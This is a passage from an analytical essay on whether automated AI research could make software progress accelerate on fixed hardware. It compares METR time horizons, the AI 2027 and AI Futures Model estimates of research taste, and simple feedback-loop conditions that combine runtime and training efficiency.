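Task length is also an imperfect guide to what AI can do, because two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Applied to a 27-hour horizon, the fitted distribution implies that people would be needed for only about 6% of research hours. Yet Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed only 46% of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex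 coding tasks related to inference.

This is partly because METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR cautions that agents do worse on messier work and that the horizon compares them with someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

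This matters less than it seems to for r_C, which depends on how fast the horizon grows. Even if an AI's horizon were 30 times shorter on real research than on METR's tasks, r_C would be the same as long as both horizons doubled at the same rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and this untested bias could change the doubling time too.

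The larger worry is how fast horizons grow on real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted. Four months is too short to establish a new growth rate, but if horizons on real research took more than 15 months to double, the capability condition would fail even with Tadepalli's central values for everything else.

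A doubling of the horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models reached a horizon of about an hour only in early 2025, so some of the growth since 2023 may have been easy to achieve. This can't explain the latest figures, though, because horizons kept doubling at least as fast after models had passed that easier range.

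### Missing inputs and mismatched periods

Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion. A fixed supply of this compute could add another ceiling. Software would have to raise that ceiling quickly enough too, which would give training efficiency a direct role.

Counting experiment compute as a research input also changes the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two thirds of the weight and staff the other third. With these weights, research inputs grew at a rate of about 1.15 a year, and r_E falls to 0.8. Tadepalli uses this growth rate as the top of his range for research effort, but keeps staff growth as his central estimate because his model covers only the supply of research labour.

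Using a broader group of researchers has the opposite effect. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year, a rate of 0.21, which would make r_E about 4.4. Tadepalli's range excludes this figure. Staff at leading companies are probably a better measure of frontier research, but his preferred estimate of running costs comes from open-weight models, which other developers often make. The numerator and denominator of r_E may therefore describe different groups of researchers.

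The estimates also cover different periods. Tadepalli measures staff growth mainly from late 2022, while the estimate of running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the training estimates go back to 2012. If research staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing the older gains by recent staff growth understates the returns.

Tadepalli also considers his model unsuitable for studying full automation, because in it people always keep some share of the tasks. If AI could do all of them, the ceiling set by human work would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. The capability condition therefore matters most on the way to full automation, which some experts expect within a few years. The model also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, because an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient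 at that task.

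## The view that better research judgement could be enough by itself

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is the part of AI 2027 that covers progress after AI takes over coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland give research judgement a much larger role than Tadepalli does. They call it "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They think better taste could make progress accelerate even if the number of AI copies hardly mattered.

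The online comment *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that the very best researchers in a field may have about ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and experience are nearly the same. If such small differences matter so much, AI systems that differ from people far more could have much better taste. If an automated researcher then doubles its taste, and the next doubling takes less time than the first, taste would improve faster and faster, which the comment calls a "Tastularity".

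Lifland had already defined taste concretely in a simulation from early 2024. In *Pseudocode for the model*, research teams draw on a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. A team with taste T picks T of them at random and runs the one with the largest expected efficiency gain relative to the working time it needs. A higher T is worth more when the experiments differ more in quality, and worth nothing when they are all equally good. If one standard deviation in quality doubles an experiment's value, the best of 10 is typically worth about 2.9 times as much as the median experiment, and the best of 100 about 5.7 times.

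### Why scarce experiments favour judgement over headcount

Suppose the hypothetical cluster has room for 100 experiments a month, and one in ten leads to an improvement. If the developer doubles the number of researchers, the cluster still has room for only 100 experiments. If the researchers instead get better at choosing, and one experiment in five succeeds, the developer gets 20 improvements a month from the same chips. For this reason *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, which describes an attempt to measure taste in AI models, calls it a "compute efficiency multiplier". (The success rate can't rise above 100%, so after a tenfold gain, better taste would have to find bigger improvements.)

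Extra researchers still help a little, partly by getting more out of each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 30 times as many researchers would make software progress about three times faster. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page concluded that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after full automation.

Taste also matters for the common objection that research can't become more than ten times faster if AI can't speed up a step that takes 10% of researchers' time. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this limit on takeoff speed would hold only if researchers kept doing the same experiments. Someone who picks experiments that are five times as valuable makes five times the progress, even if each one takes as long as before.

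### How AI 2027 reached 5 and 417

The forecast begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times faster. The company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 of these agents for every human researcher it has. People still choose the experiments. The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which has the same advantages in speed and numbers and is as good as the best human at all AI research, including choosing experiments.

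Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. But experiments would take as long to run as before, so they estimate the overall gain by multiplying several smaller ones. They then do the same for the superhuman researcher:

| Source of the speed-up | Superhuman coder | Added by superhuman researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
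| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping runs early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better taste from more researchers | | 2 to 8 |
| Better taste from better researchers | | 1.5 to 5 |
| Combined speed-up | 5.8 | 417, including 5 from the coder |

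They round the first result down to 5. They write that the second "feels too high" and instead use 25, based on two other methods.

One method starts from the fact that a researcher who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed from informal polls that research would run at 40% of its usual pace with a tenth of the compute, and at 22% with a thirtieth. (Their formula gives 26% for a thirtieth.) At 22%, researchers who are 30 times faster would make progress about 7 times faster. Having 30 times as many of them multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. The loss of diversity then roughly halves the result, leaving progress 26 times faster.

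For the other method, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. The survey asked how much faster AI would progress if everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. The answers averaged about 5. They double this to get the effect on software alone, then multiply by the same 2.5 to get 24.

The close agreement between the two methods surprised them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Both methods use the factor of 2.5, which comes from their own survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

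The same eight people's median estimate was that a company would progress 3.25 times faster if all its researchers had the taste of its best one instead of its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. They square 3.25 to get roughly 10, which raises the speed-up from 25 to 250. By comparison, a 30-fold increase in headcount only triples the pace.

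In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next on fixed hardware, then divide that time by the speed-up from AI. Their median estimate for the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one is 19 years of human work. With a speed-up that rises from 25 to 250 times, the step takes about four months. AI 2027 has no equation that turns training progress into research taste.

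Compute for running AI determines only the size of the AI workforce. The leading company is expected to have the equivalent of 10 million H100s (a widely used AI chip) in 2027. With 5% of that, it could run 200,000 copies of its AI.

### The condition in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, replaces the milestone-by-milestone guesses with equations. Research effort is taste, T, multiplied by experiment throughput, X, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute:

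growth rate of A = constant × T × X / A^β

Here A is again the level of software, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Coding labour and compute substitute poorly for each other in X, so if experiment compute is fixed, extra coders add less and less. Taste multiplies the whole product, so that limit doesn't apply to it.

An AI's research taste depends on effective training compute, which rises in proportion to A. Each tenfold increase in effective compute moves the AI up the human range by a fixed number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of its experiments by a fixed factor, about 1.5 in the original version. AI Futures Project based its estimate of how fast the AI moves up this range on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures.

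If training compute and X stay fixed, taste grows as A^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software. The equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, a condition that AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity". In the median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the condition fails. When software becomes ten times as efficient, taste becomes about 1.8 times as good, but further progress becomes about 2.1 times as hard.

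AI Futures Project expresses this as the time each doubling of AI's speed-up takes, compared with the doubling before:

2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = about 1.2

Each doubling thus takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in AI 2027 each took about 30% less time than the last. The difference comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. The new values are very uncertain. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

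Takeoff can still be fast when the condition fails, because the full model includes growing compute and further gains in coding. With Lifland's values, the model gives a 26% chance that AI takes a year or less to go from fully automating coding to far surpassing the best humans at almost every cognitive task.

An explosion from taste alone happens through gains in training efficiency, and runtime efficiency contributes little to this loop. In the model, 5% of the company's compute goes to automated coders and 1% to an AI that matches the best human's taste. Running AIs more efficiently would add coding labour, but that labour matters less and less as experiments become the bottleneck. The model has no separate variable for runtime efficiency, since coders also become more productive as effective training compute rises.

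### New values in 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters revised their estimates of taste, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. Lifland raised his estimate of the "taste slope", the rate at which AI climbs the human range, from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the ratio of top to median human taste from 3.7 to 4. The two other forecasters chose higher slopes.

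In these equations, m is proportional to the slope multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio. If β and everything else stay at the 2025 median, the new values imply:

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top-to-median ratio | m | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Third forecaster, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
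| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

So forecasters who use the same model and similar evidence make estimates on both sides of the threshold. The update also made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower overall, because the model now includes the time a developer needs to retrain its AI with each round of improvements.

### Whether anyone can measure taste

Both forecasts depend heavily on the gap between median and top researchers, but the evidence for that gap is weak. Part of it is eight friends' impressions of their colleagues, and a researcher's reputation may partly reflect luck. Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to the very high pay that AI companies offer their top researchers. This suggests the companies believe the gap is large, but they could also be paying for engineering skill or knowledge of a competitor's methods.

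Direct tests of AI models' research judgement have begun, with mixed results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored the models by their agreement with experienced researchers. They let the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Even then, they estimated that the researchers agreed with each other only 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

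A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used very little reasoning, too little for either to form a considered opinion. Experts can also be wrong about which project would succeed, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a model is right. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. If checkable tasks are the better test, AI is closer to expert taste than the *TASTE* result suggests, but P-Zero had not yet published its evaluation.

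### Beyond the best humans

An explosion needs taste to keep improving well past the human range, where nobody has any data. Under the original values, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable. One critic of the model had no idea whether that was realistic. The forecasters replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so the gains eventually shrink. They also cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that each standard deviation of taste is worth about as much near the top of the human range as lower down.

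That supports the assumption within the human range but provides little evidence about what happens nine standard deviations up. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue for going further on the grounds that it would be a strange coincidence if the best living researcher were also close to the best possible one. They think taste could improve at least 1,000-fold beyond the top humans, though they call this kind of reasoning "highly speculative". Their argument makes it plausible that there is a lot of room for improvement, but the explosion condition depends on how quickly AI can use that room compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find.

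They also argue that historical efficiency data understate the value of better AI. They write that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never match the best chess programs. Some new abilities may likewise be out of reach for older algorithms at any amount of compute. They therefore think Davidson should have more than doubled r to account for better models. Their own median r was about 4, compared with his 1.2.

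### Whether taste needs experiments

In *You Can't Skip Exploration*, Oliver Sourbut challenges the idea that research taste can improve while experiments stay scarce. He argues that people acquire taste in a field mainly by running experiments in it and seeing the results. Taste also goes out of date as research moves on, and in AI this can happen quickly. An AI could learn a lot from old lab notes and interviews with experts, but much of what experts know never gets written down.

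If Sourbut is right, a fixed supply of experiments slows the growth of taste as well as the testing of ideas. The AI Futures Model leaves out this effect because its measure of taste depends on effective training compute and not on how many experiments the developer has run. Including the effect would probably lower m, which in the median case is already too low for an explosion.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* takes nearly the opposite position, that a researcher with enough taste could design the next system from the results of past experiments alone. A reply in the same discussion makes the more modest suggestion that a developer could train AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of large and small experiments, more than any person could practise on, and then skip those whose results the AI could already predict. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) similarly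 has a language model predict, from descriptions of two research ideas, which will do better on a set of benchmarks. It hypothesises that models can learn this intuition from countless papers more efficiently than people do from experience.

Sourbut agrees that AI has advantages here, since copies can pool what they learn from every experiment and spend far longer thinking about each result. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that it may be hard to build good training for research taste, because checking whether code passes its tests is much easier than checking whether research matters. They give a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher requires a new scientific advance, which would take human researchers alone roughly 2 to 15 years.

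## How separating the channels changes the explosion condition

The models described so far differ in how they combine the effects of cheaper AI and better AI. A small model with one variable for training efficiency and one for runtime efficiency makes it easier to see why. The derivation below applies the standard law of motion twice and doesn't come from a published model.

### One law of motion for each efficiency

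Let N be runtime efficiency and T training efficiency, and set both to 1 at the moment of full automation. Hardware stays fixed, and the developer uses every training gain to make a better model. Research effort, measured in multiples of the original automated workforce, is then:

E = N × T^γ

γ (gamma) is the value of a training gain in copies. Doubling T helps research as much as doubling the number of copies γ times. (Whitfill and Wu used the same letter for the weight of compute in research, which is a different quantity.) Multiplying N by T^γ assumes that a better model raises the output of every copy by the same factor, however many copies there are.

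Suppose that a fixed share of the effort goes to each kind of improvement, and that each has its own law of motion:

growth rate of N = a × E^(λ_N) / N^(β_N)

growth rate of T = b × E^(λ_T) / T^(β_T)

The constants a and b affect the speed but not the threshold. Each efficiency has its own returns to research effort, r_N = λ_N/β_N and r_T = λ_T/β_T.

To find the threshold, imagine that effort grows at a steady rate. For every doubling of effort, N doubles r_N times and T doubles r_T times. Each doubling of T is worth γ doublings of copies, so the two gains together supply r_N + γ × r_T doublings of effort. If that is more than one, AI supplies more effort than steady growth requires, and progress speeds up. The explosion condition is therefore:

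r_N + γ × r_T > 1

For example, if r_N and r_T are both 0.7 and γ is 0.5, the sum is 1.05. A doubling of cumulative effort then raises both runtime and training efficiency by a factor of 1.62. The runtime gain multiplies the number of copies by 1.62, and the training gain has the same effect as multiplying it by a further 1.27. Together they multiply effort by about 2.07, so the loop accelerates. Neither channel could do this alone, because runtime gains contribute 0.7 to the sum and training gains 0.35, both below 1.

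The two efficiencies can start out growing at different rates, and one may slow down for a while as the other speeds up. But each adds to the effort to improve the other, so as long as γ is above 0, both eventually accelerate or both eventually slow down.

### How much depends on γ

In the hypothetical cluster, doubling training efficiency produced a better model that needed more chips per copy, so the cluster could run only about 700 copies instead of 1,000. γ has to include that loss. If each new copy does twice the work of an old one, 700 of them do the work of about 1,400 old ones, and γ is 0.5.

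The table keeps both returns at 0.7 and changes only γ. For the last column, λ is 1 for both efficiencies, and both grow at the same rate.

| γ | Value of the 700 better copies, in old copies | Work done by each better copy, compared with an old one | r_N + γ × r_T | Each doubling of the two efficiencies, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.4 times | 0.70 | 35% longer |
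| 0.25 | about 1,200 | 1.7 times | 0.88 | 13% longer |
| 0.5 | about 1,400 | 2 times | 1.05 | 5% shorter |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.8 times | 1.40 | 33% shorter |
| 1.5 | about 2,800 | 4 times | 1.75 | 52% shorter |
| 2 | 4,000 | 5.7 times | 2.10 | 66% shorter |

The sum reaches 1 when γ is about 0.43, meaning each better copy does about 1.9 times the work of an old one. In this example, progress fades if that multiple is 1.7 and accelerates if it is 2, but nobody can currently measure research ability precisely enough to distinguish the two.

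γ may also change as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better training algorithms only help if the developer has enough compute to exploit them. On fixed hardware, further algorithmic gains would eventually stop improving the model. γ would then fall to 0, and the sum in the example would drop from 1.05 to 0.7. They also mention a reason to doubt this outcome, which is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

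### How economists write the loop

Cunningham and colleagues draw the feedback as a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage increase in the output when that input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and adding up the loops' strengths gives the total strength.

The baseline model has two loops. In one, the current level of algorithms makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if the combined effect of the two loops is above 1.

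In an appendix, they add inference efficiency as a second kind of algorithmic progress. Better inference algorithms let the same chips do more AI research, which helps improve both kinds of algorithm. Their condition adds a "core feedback loop" through capability to an "inference feedback loop". With the assumptions of the small model, and r_N below 1, it becomes:

γ × r_T + γ × r_T × r_N / (1 − r_N) > 1

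This is the sum rule in another form. In the example, the core loop contributes 0.35 and the inference loop about 0.82, for a total of 1.17. The total differs from 1.05, but both expressions cross 1 at the same point.

The longer form shows how runtime gains amplify training gains. A training gain adds some effort directly. That effort reduces the compute needed to run AI, which adds 0.7 times as much effort again, then 0.49 times as much, and so on. The series 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … adds up to about 3.3, so a training loop with a strength of 0.35 is enough. If r_N were 0.9, the multiplier would be 10, and a training loop with a strength of just over 0.1 would be enough.

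This amplification depends on extra copies being useful for training research. This is an assumption of the small model, in which the same effort E drives both efficiencies. Cunningham and colleagues let capability and running compute help each kind of research by different amounts, and they suspect the inference loop is currently weak.

Their evidence is a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. Interviews with human contributors suggested a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up.

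If extra copies added nothing to training research, capability could accelerate only if γ × r_T alone exceeded 1. In the example it is 0.35, so capability would no longer accelerate. But the agents' curve comes from a single run on one small model. Spending more on one run also isn't the same as having many copies pursue different ideas, and a better agent might keep finding improvements for longer.

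AI could also improve runtime efficiency without improving training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where developers can easily check results, as in inference optimization but not architecture design. If AI could improve only runtime efficiency, r_N above 1 would make the number of AI copies grow at an accelerating rate without making each copy more intelligent.

The same method works for any number of research fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and growth pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

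To test the explosion condition, a modeller lists how strongly each stock, such as algorithms or compute, affects the growth of every other stock. The largest eigenvalue of that table measures the combined strength of all direct and indirect effects. Cunningham and colleagues apply this test to their two kinds of algorithm. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. That simulation includes economic feedback, so it doesn't show that software could accelerate on fixed hardware.

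### Which links economists can measure

For the training channel, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition to three quantities:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to training efficiency > 1

The first is r, the returns for training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives an r of 1.

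They consider the third quantity the best measured. Across many models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling training efficiency should add just as much if better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, but they may not be when the algorithms help more at larger scales.

The middle quantity, the gain in research productivity per index point, is the hardest to measure. Surveys of how much AI helps engineers don't measure this gain directly, because they cover the total benefit of using AI rather than the extra benefit of a slightly better model. The earlier threshold of 15% more research productivity per index point follows from the other two quantities, since the index rises by about 6.5 points for every unit of continuous growth in training efficiency, and 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

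Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating elasticities indirectly, from spending. If a developer divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the share it spends on an input equals that input's elasticity. So if running AI researchers takes 30% of research spending, 10% more automated researchers should raise total research effort by about 3%.

They also need to know how many copies a better model is worth. They infer a rate from an older study of trading training compute for inference compute. Combined with the 4.5 points, that rate makes doubling training efficiency worth as much as running two to four times as many copies, so γ would be between about 1 and 2. They warn that this calculation combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

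With human labour and experiment compute fixed, the sum rule can use the same spending share, S:

S × (r_N + γ × r_T) > 1

If both returns are 1 and γ is between 1 and 2, the minimum share of research spending that must go to running AI for training gains alone to sustain acceleration is between half and all, depending on γ. Including runtime gains lowers that minimum to between a third and a half. These figures leave out any savings on experiments, but they give an idea of how much runtime gains can matter before full automation.

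Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that S is rising quickly, but it doesn't show how large S is, because the starting share is unknown and compute is only part of research spending.

They ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The most informative test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

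The paper gives no numerical estimate for the inference loop, so even good measurements of all three quantities would leave out part of the feedback. Two of its authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### Why there are three rules

The one-variable rule, the sum rule and the minimum rule all follow from the same test. Let e_N be the percentage increase in research effort when runtime efficiency rises by 1%, and let e_T be the same for training efficiency. The condition is:

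e_N × r_N + e_T × r_T > 1

If only copies count, e_N is 1 and e_T is 0, so the explosion condition becomes r_N > 1. In the training-only case of Chan and colleagues, e_N is 0 and e_T is 1, so the condition becomes r_T > 1.

The sum rule applies if better models multiply the output of every copy. A 1% rise in N then raises effort by 1%, and a 1% rise in T raises it by γ%, however large N and T are. A developer that makes little progress in one channel can make up for it with more progress in the other.

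The minimum rule applies if research needs two inputs that can't replace each other. In the simplest version, e_N and e_T always add up to 1, so the condition depends on a weighted average of the two returns. The scarcer input gets more weight, because adding more of the abundant one hardly helps. As the gap widens, the weight on the scarcer input approaches 1, and the average approaches the lower of the two returns.

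Suppose r_N is 0.7 and r_T is 2, with equal weights at first. The weighted average is 1.35, so progress accelerates. But training efficiency grows faster than runtime efficiency, and copies become scarce. When the weight on copies passes about 77%, the average falls below 1 and progress slows. Under the sum rule with γ at 0.5, the same returns give 1.7, so progress would accelerate without end.

The rules can give different answers for the same returns:

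| r_N | r_T | Copies only | Sum, with γ at 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.1 |

The last row is the only one where all three rules predict acceleration. In the second row, counting copies gives the right answer if better models simply multiply output, but the wrong answer if research needs both kinds of progress.

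The last column simplifies Tadepalli's model, where the two requirements are efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do. Training gains can contribute to both, because Tadepalli counts better work on tasks AI can already do as efficiency.

His efficiency condition is therefore a sum rule if it includes every gain in quality. With r_N and r_T at 0.7 and γ at 0.5, the sum is 1.05, so the efficiency condition is met. The capability condition is met only if each doubling of training efficiency also raises the ceiling set by human work by more than about 1.4 doublings.

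This suggests that the sum and minimum rules apply at different stages. While people still do some necessary tasks, an explosion requires that the sum exceed 1 and that the human share of the work shrink fast enough. After full automation, a sum above 1 is enough unless something else, such as experiment compute, limits research.

### When a merged model gives the wrong answer

A model with one variable can still give the right threshold. If A is defined as N × T^γ, then r for A is r_N + γ × r_T, and the usual condition r > 1 becomes the sum rule, r_N + γ × r_T > 1. Eth and Davidson's definition of a software doubling works this way in principle.

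Davidson and Houlden's conversion rate of 2 also splits into the two channels. Half a doubling comes from runtime efficiency, so r_N is half of 1.4, or 0.7. The other one and a half doublings come from quality, so γ is 1.5. The sum is 0.7 + 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.8, the same as their figure of 1.4 × 2 before later adjustments.

Measuring A in some other way introduces errors. For example, a model that tracks only one efficiency can understate the case for an explosion. If the two efficiencies have equal returns, and better models have value beyond the extra copies, the true condition is r × (1 + γ) > 1. The measured r would then only need to exceed about 0.67 if γ is 0.5, or about 0.33 if γ is 2.

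Eth and Davidson partly correct for this by multiplying r by up to two to account for new capabilities. With equal returns, that has the same effect as a γ of up to 1. A modeller who applied their correction and also added a separate training term would count the value of better models twice.

A second kind of double counting is easier to miss. The earlier technique cuts the compute needed for training to a quarter and the compute needed for running to half. Suppose that each doubling of training efficiency makes a copy twice as good at research but means it takes 1.4 times as much compute to run, so γ is 0.5. The developer in the cluster example can then use the technique to run 1,000 copies of a model four times as good, which is equivalent to 4,000 old copies. The formula for E gives the same answer, 2 × 4^0.5 = 4.

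A modeller who sees that each better copy does twice the work might set γ to 1 instead. The formula then gives 2 × 4 = 8, or 8,000 old copies. That would require 2,000 copies of the better model, but the cluster has room for only 1,000.

This mistake can change whether the model predicts an explosion. If all progress were of this kind, with r_N at 0.4 and r_T at 0.8, the correct sum would be 0.8, but the mistaken sum would be 1.2. Using Davidson and Houlden's conversion rate of 2 as γ in the sum rule causes a similar error, because their rate already includes the benefit of smaller models. Adding r_N separately would give 3.5 instead of 2.8.

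A merged model also overstates the case for an explosion if it lets fast progress of one kind make up for slow progress of the other when research needs both. For example, a modeller might combine fast growth in the range of tasks AI can do with slow growth in the number of copies and get an r well above 1, even if the returns for copies alone are too low to sustain acceleration.

Many estimates of r use training data and apply the result to the whole loop. Under the sum rule, the error can go either way. The training estimate is exactly right when:

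γ = 1 − r_N / r_T

A training-based estimate of r understates the strength of the loop when γ is above the break-even value and overstates it when γ is below. If the training and runtime returns are equal, any positive γ makes the estimate too low. If training returns are twice as high as runtime returns, as happens when all progress comes from smaller models, the estimate is too high unless γ is at least 0.5. A modeller therefore can't tell whether a training-based r is too low or too high without also knowing the runtime returns and the value of a better model.

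## Whether runtime savings can buy better research through longer thinking

The sum rule counts a runtime gain only as extra copies, but a developer can also use it for more thinking. If the compute needed to run each researcher in the hypothetical cluster halves, the developer can run 2,000 researchers instead of 1,000, or keep 1,000 and have each do twice as much thinking on every task. If the extra thinking makes them better researchers, runtime progress produces some of the improvement in quality that the models discussed so far attribute only to training progress.

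### Ways to use more compute on one task

The simplest way to have a model think longer is to have it write a longer chain of reasoning. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out more steps gives it more computation and more chances to correct itself. In late 2024, OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length. Agents can work for hours, running code and reading the results between steps.

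A developer can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of solving it within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 100. The developer still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if a program can test it but hard if the attempts are research proposals.

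Search combines longer reasoning with sampling. The model extends several partial solutions, scores them and uses more compute on the promising ones. Game-playing programs use search to look ahead before each move.

Performance often rises by about the same amount each time compute doubles. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that 100 times more inference compute commonly raises a reasoning model's score from about 20% to 80%, or about nine percentage points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another nine points requires adding as much compute as the model already uses.

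### Trade-offs measured before reasoning models

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far compute during play could replace training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself, and saved 2,800 snapshots. Each snapshot played 1,024 matches against every other. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and replies before it plays, and Jones varied the size of this search from 1 position to 512.

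Ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less compute during play. On the largest board, this rate held until the search had shrunk to a single position. The result surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less compute during play than in training. He explained that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position.

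Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI reanalysed the Hex data in 2023 and studied several other techniques. Their approximate results were:

| Technique | Saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 5 times less running compute | 16 times more training compute |
| Pruning a large image model | 10 times less running compute | 5 times more training compute |
| Searching more moves in Hex, for weaker players | 10 times less training compute | 40 times more running compute |
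| Writing many programs and submitting ten | 10 times less training compute | 28 times more running compute |
| Writing many programs and testing all of them | 1,000 times less training compute | 1 million times more running compute |

As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of either training or runtime compute in exchange for somewhat more than one of the other. For most tasks, they thought combining techniques could save two or three orders of magnitude at most. They had little confidence in the last row, which extrapolates far beyond the data. On a set of maths problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping, even when one correct answer among them was enough. The exchange rate in Hex also changed with the level of play. It almost reversed among strong players, and at perfect play no trade was possible.

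### What reasoning models and agents gain

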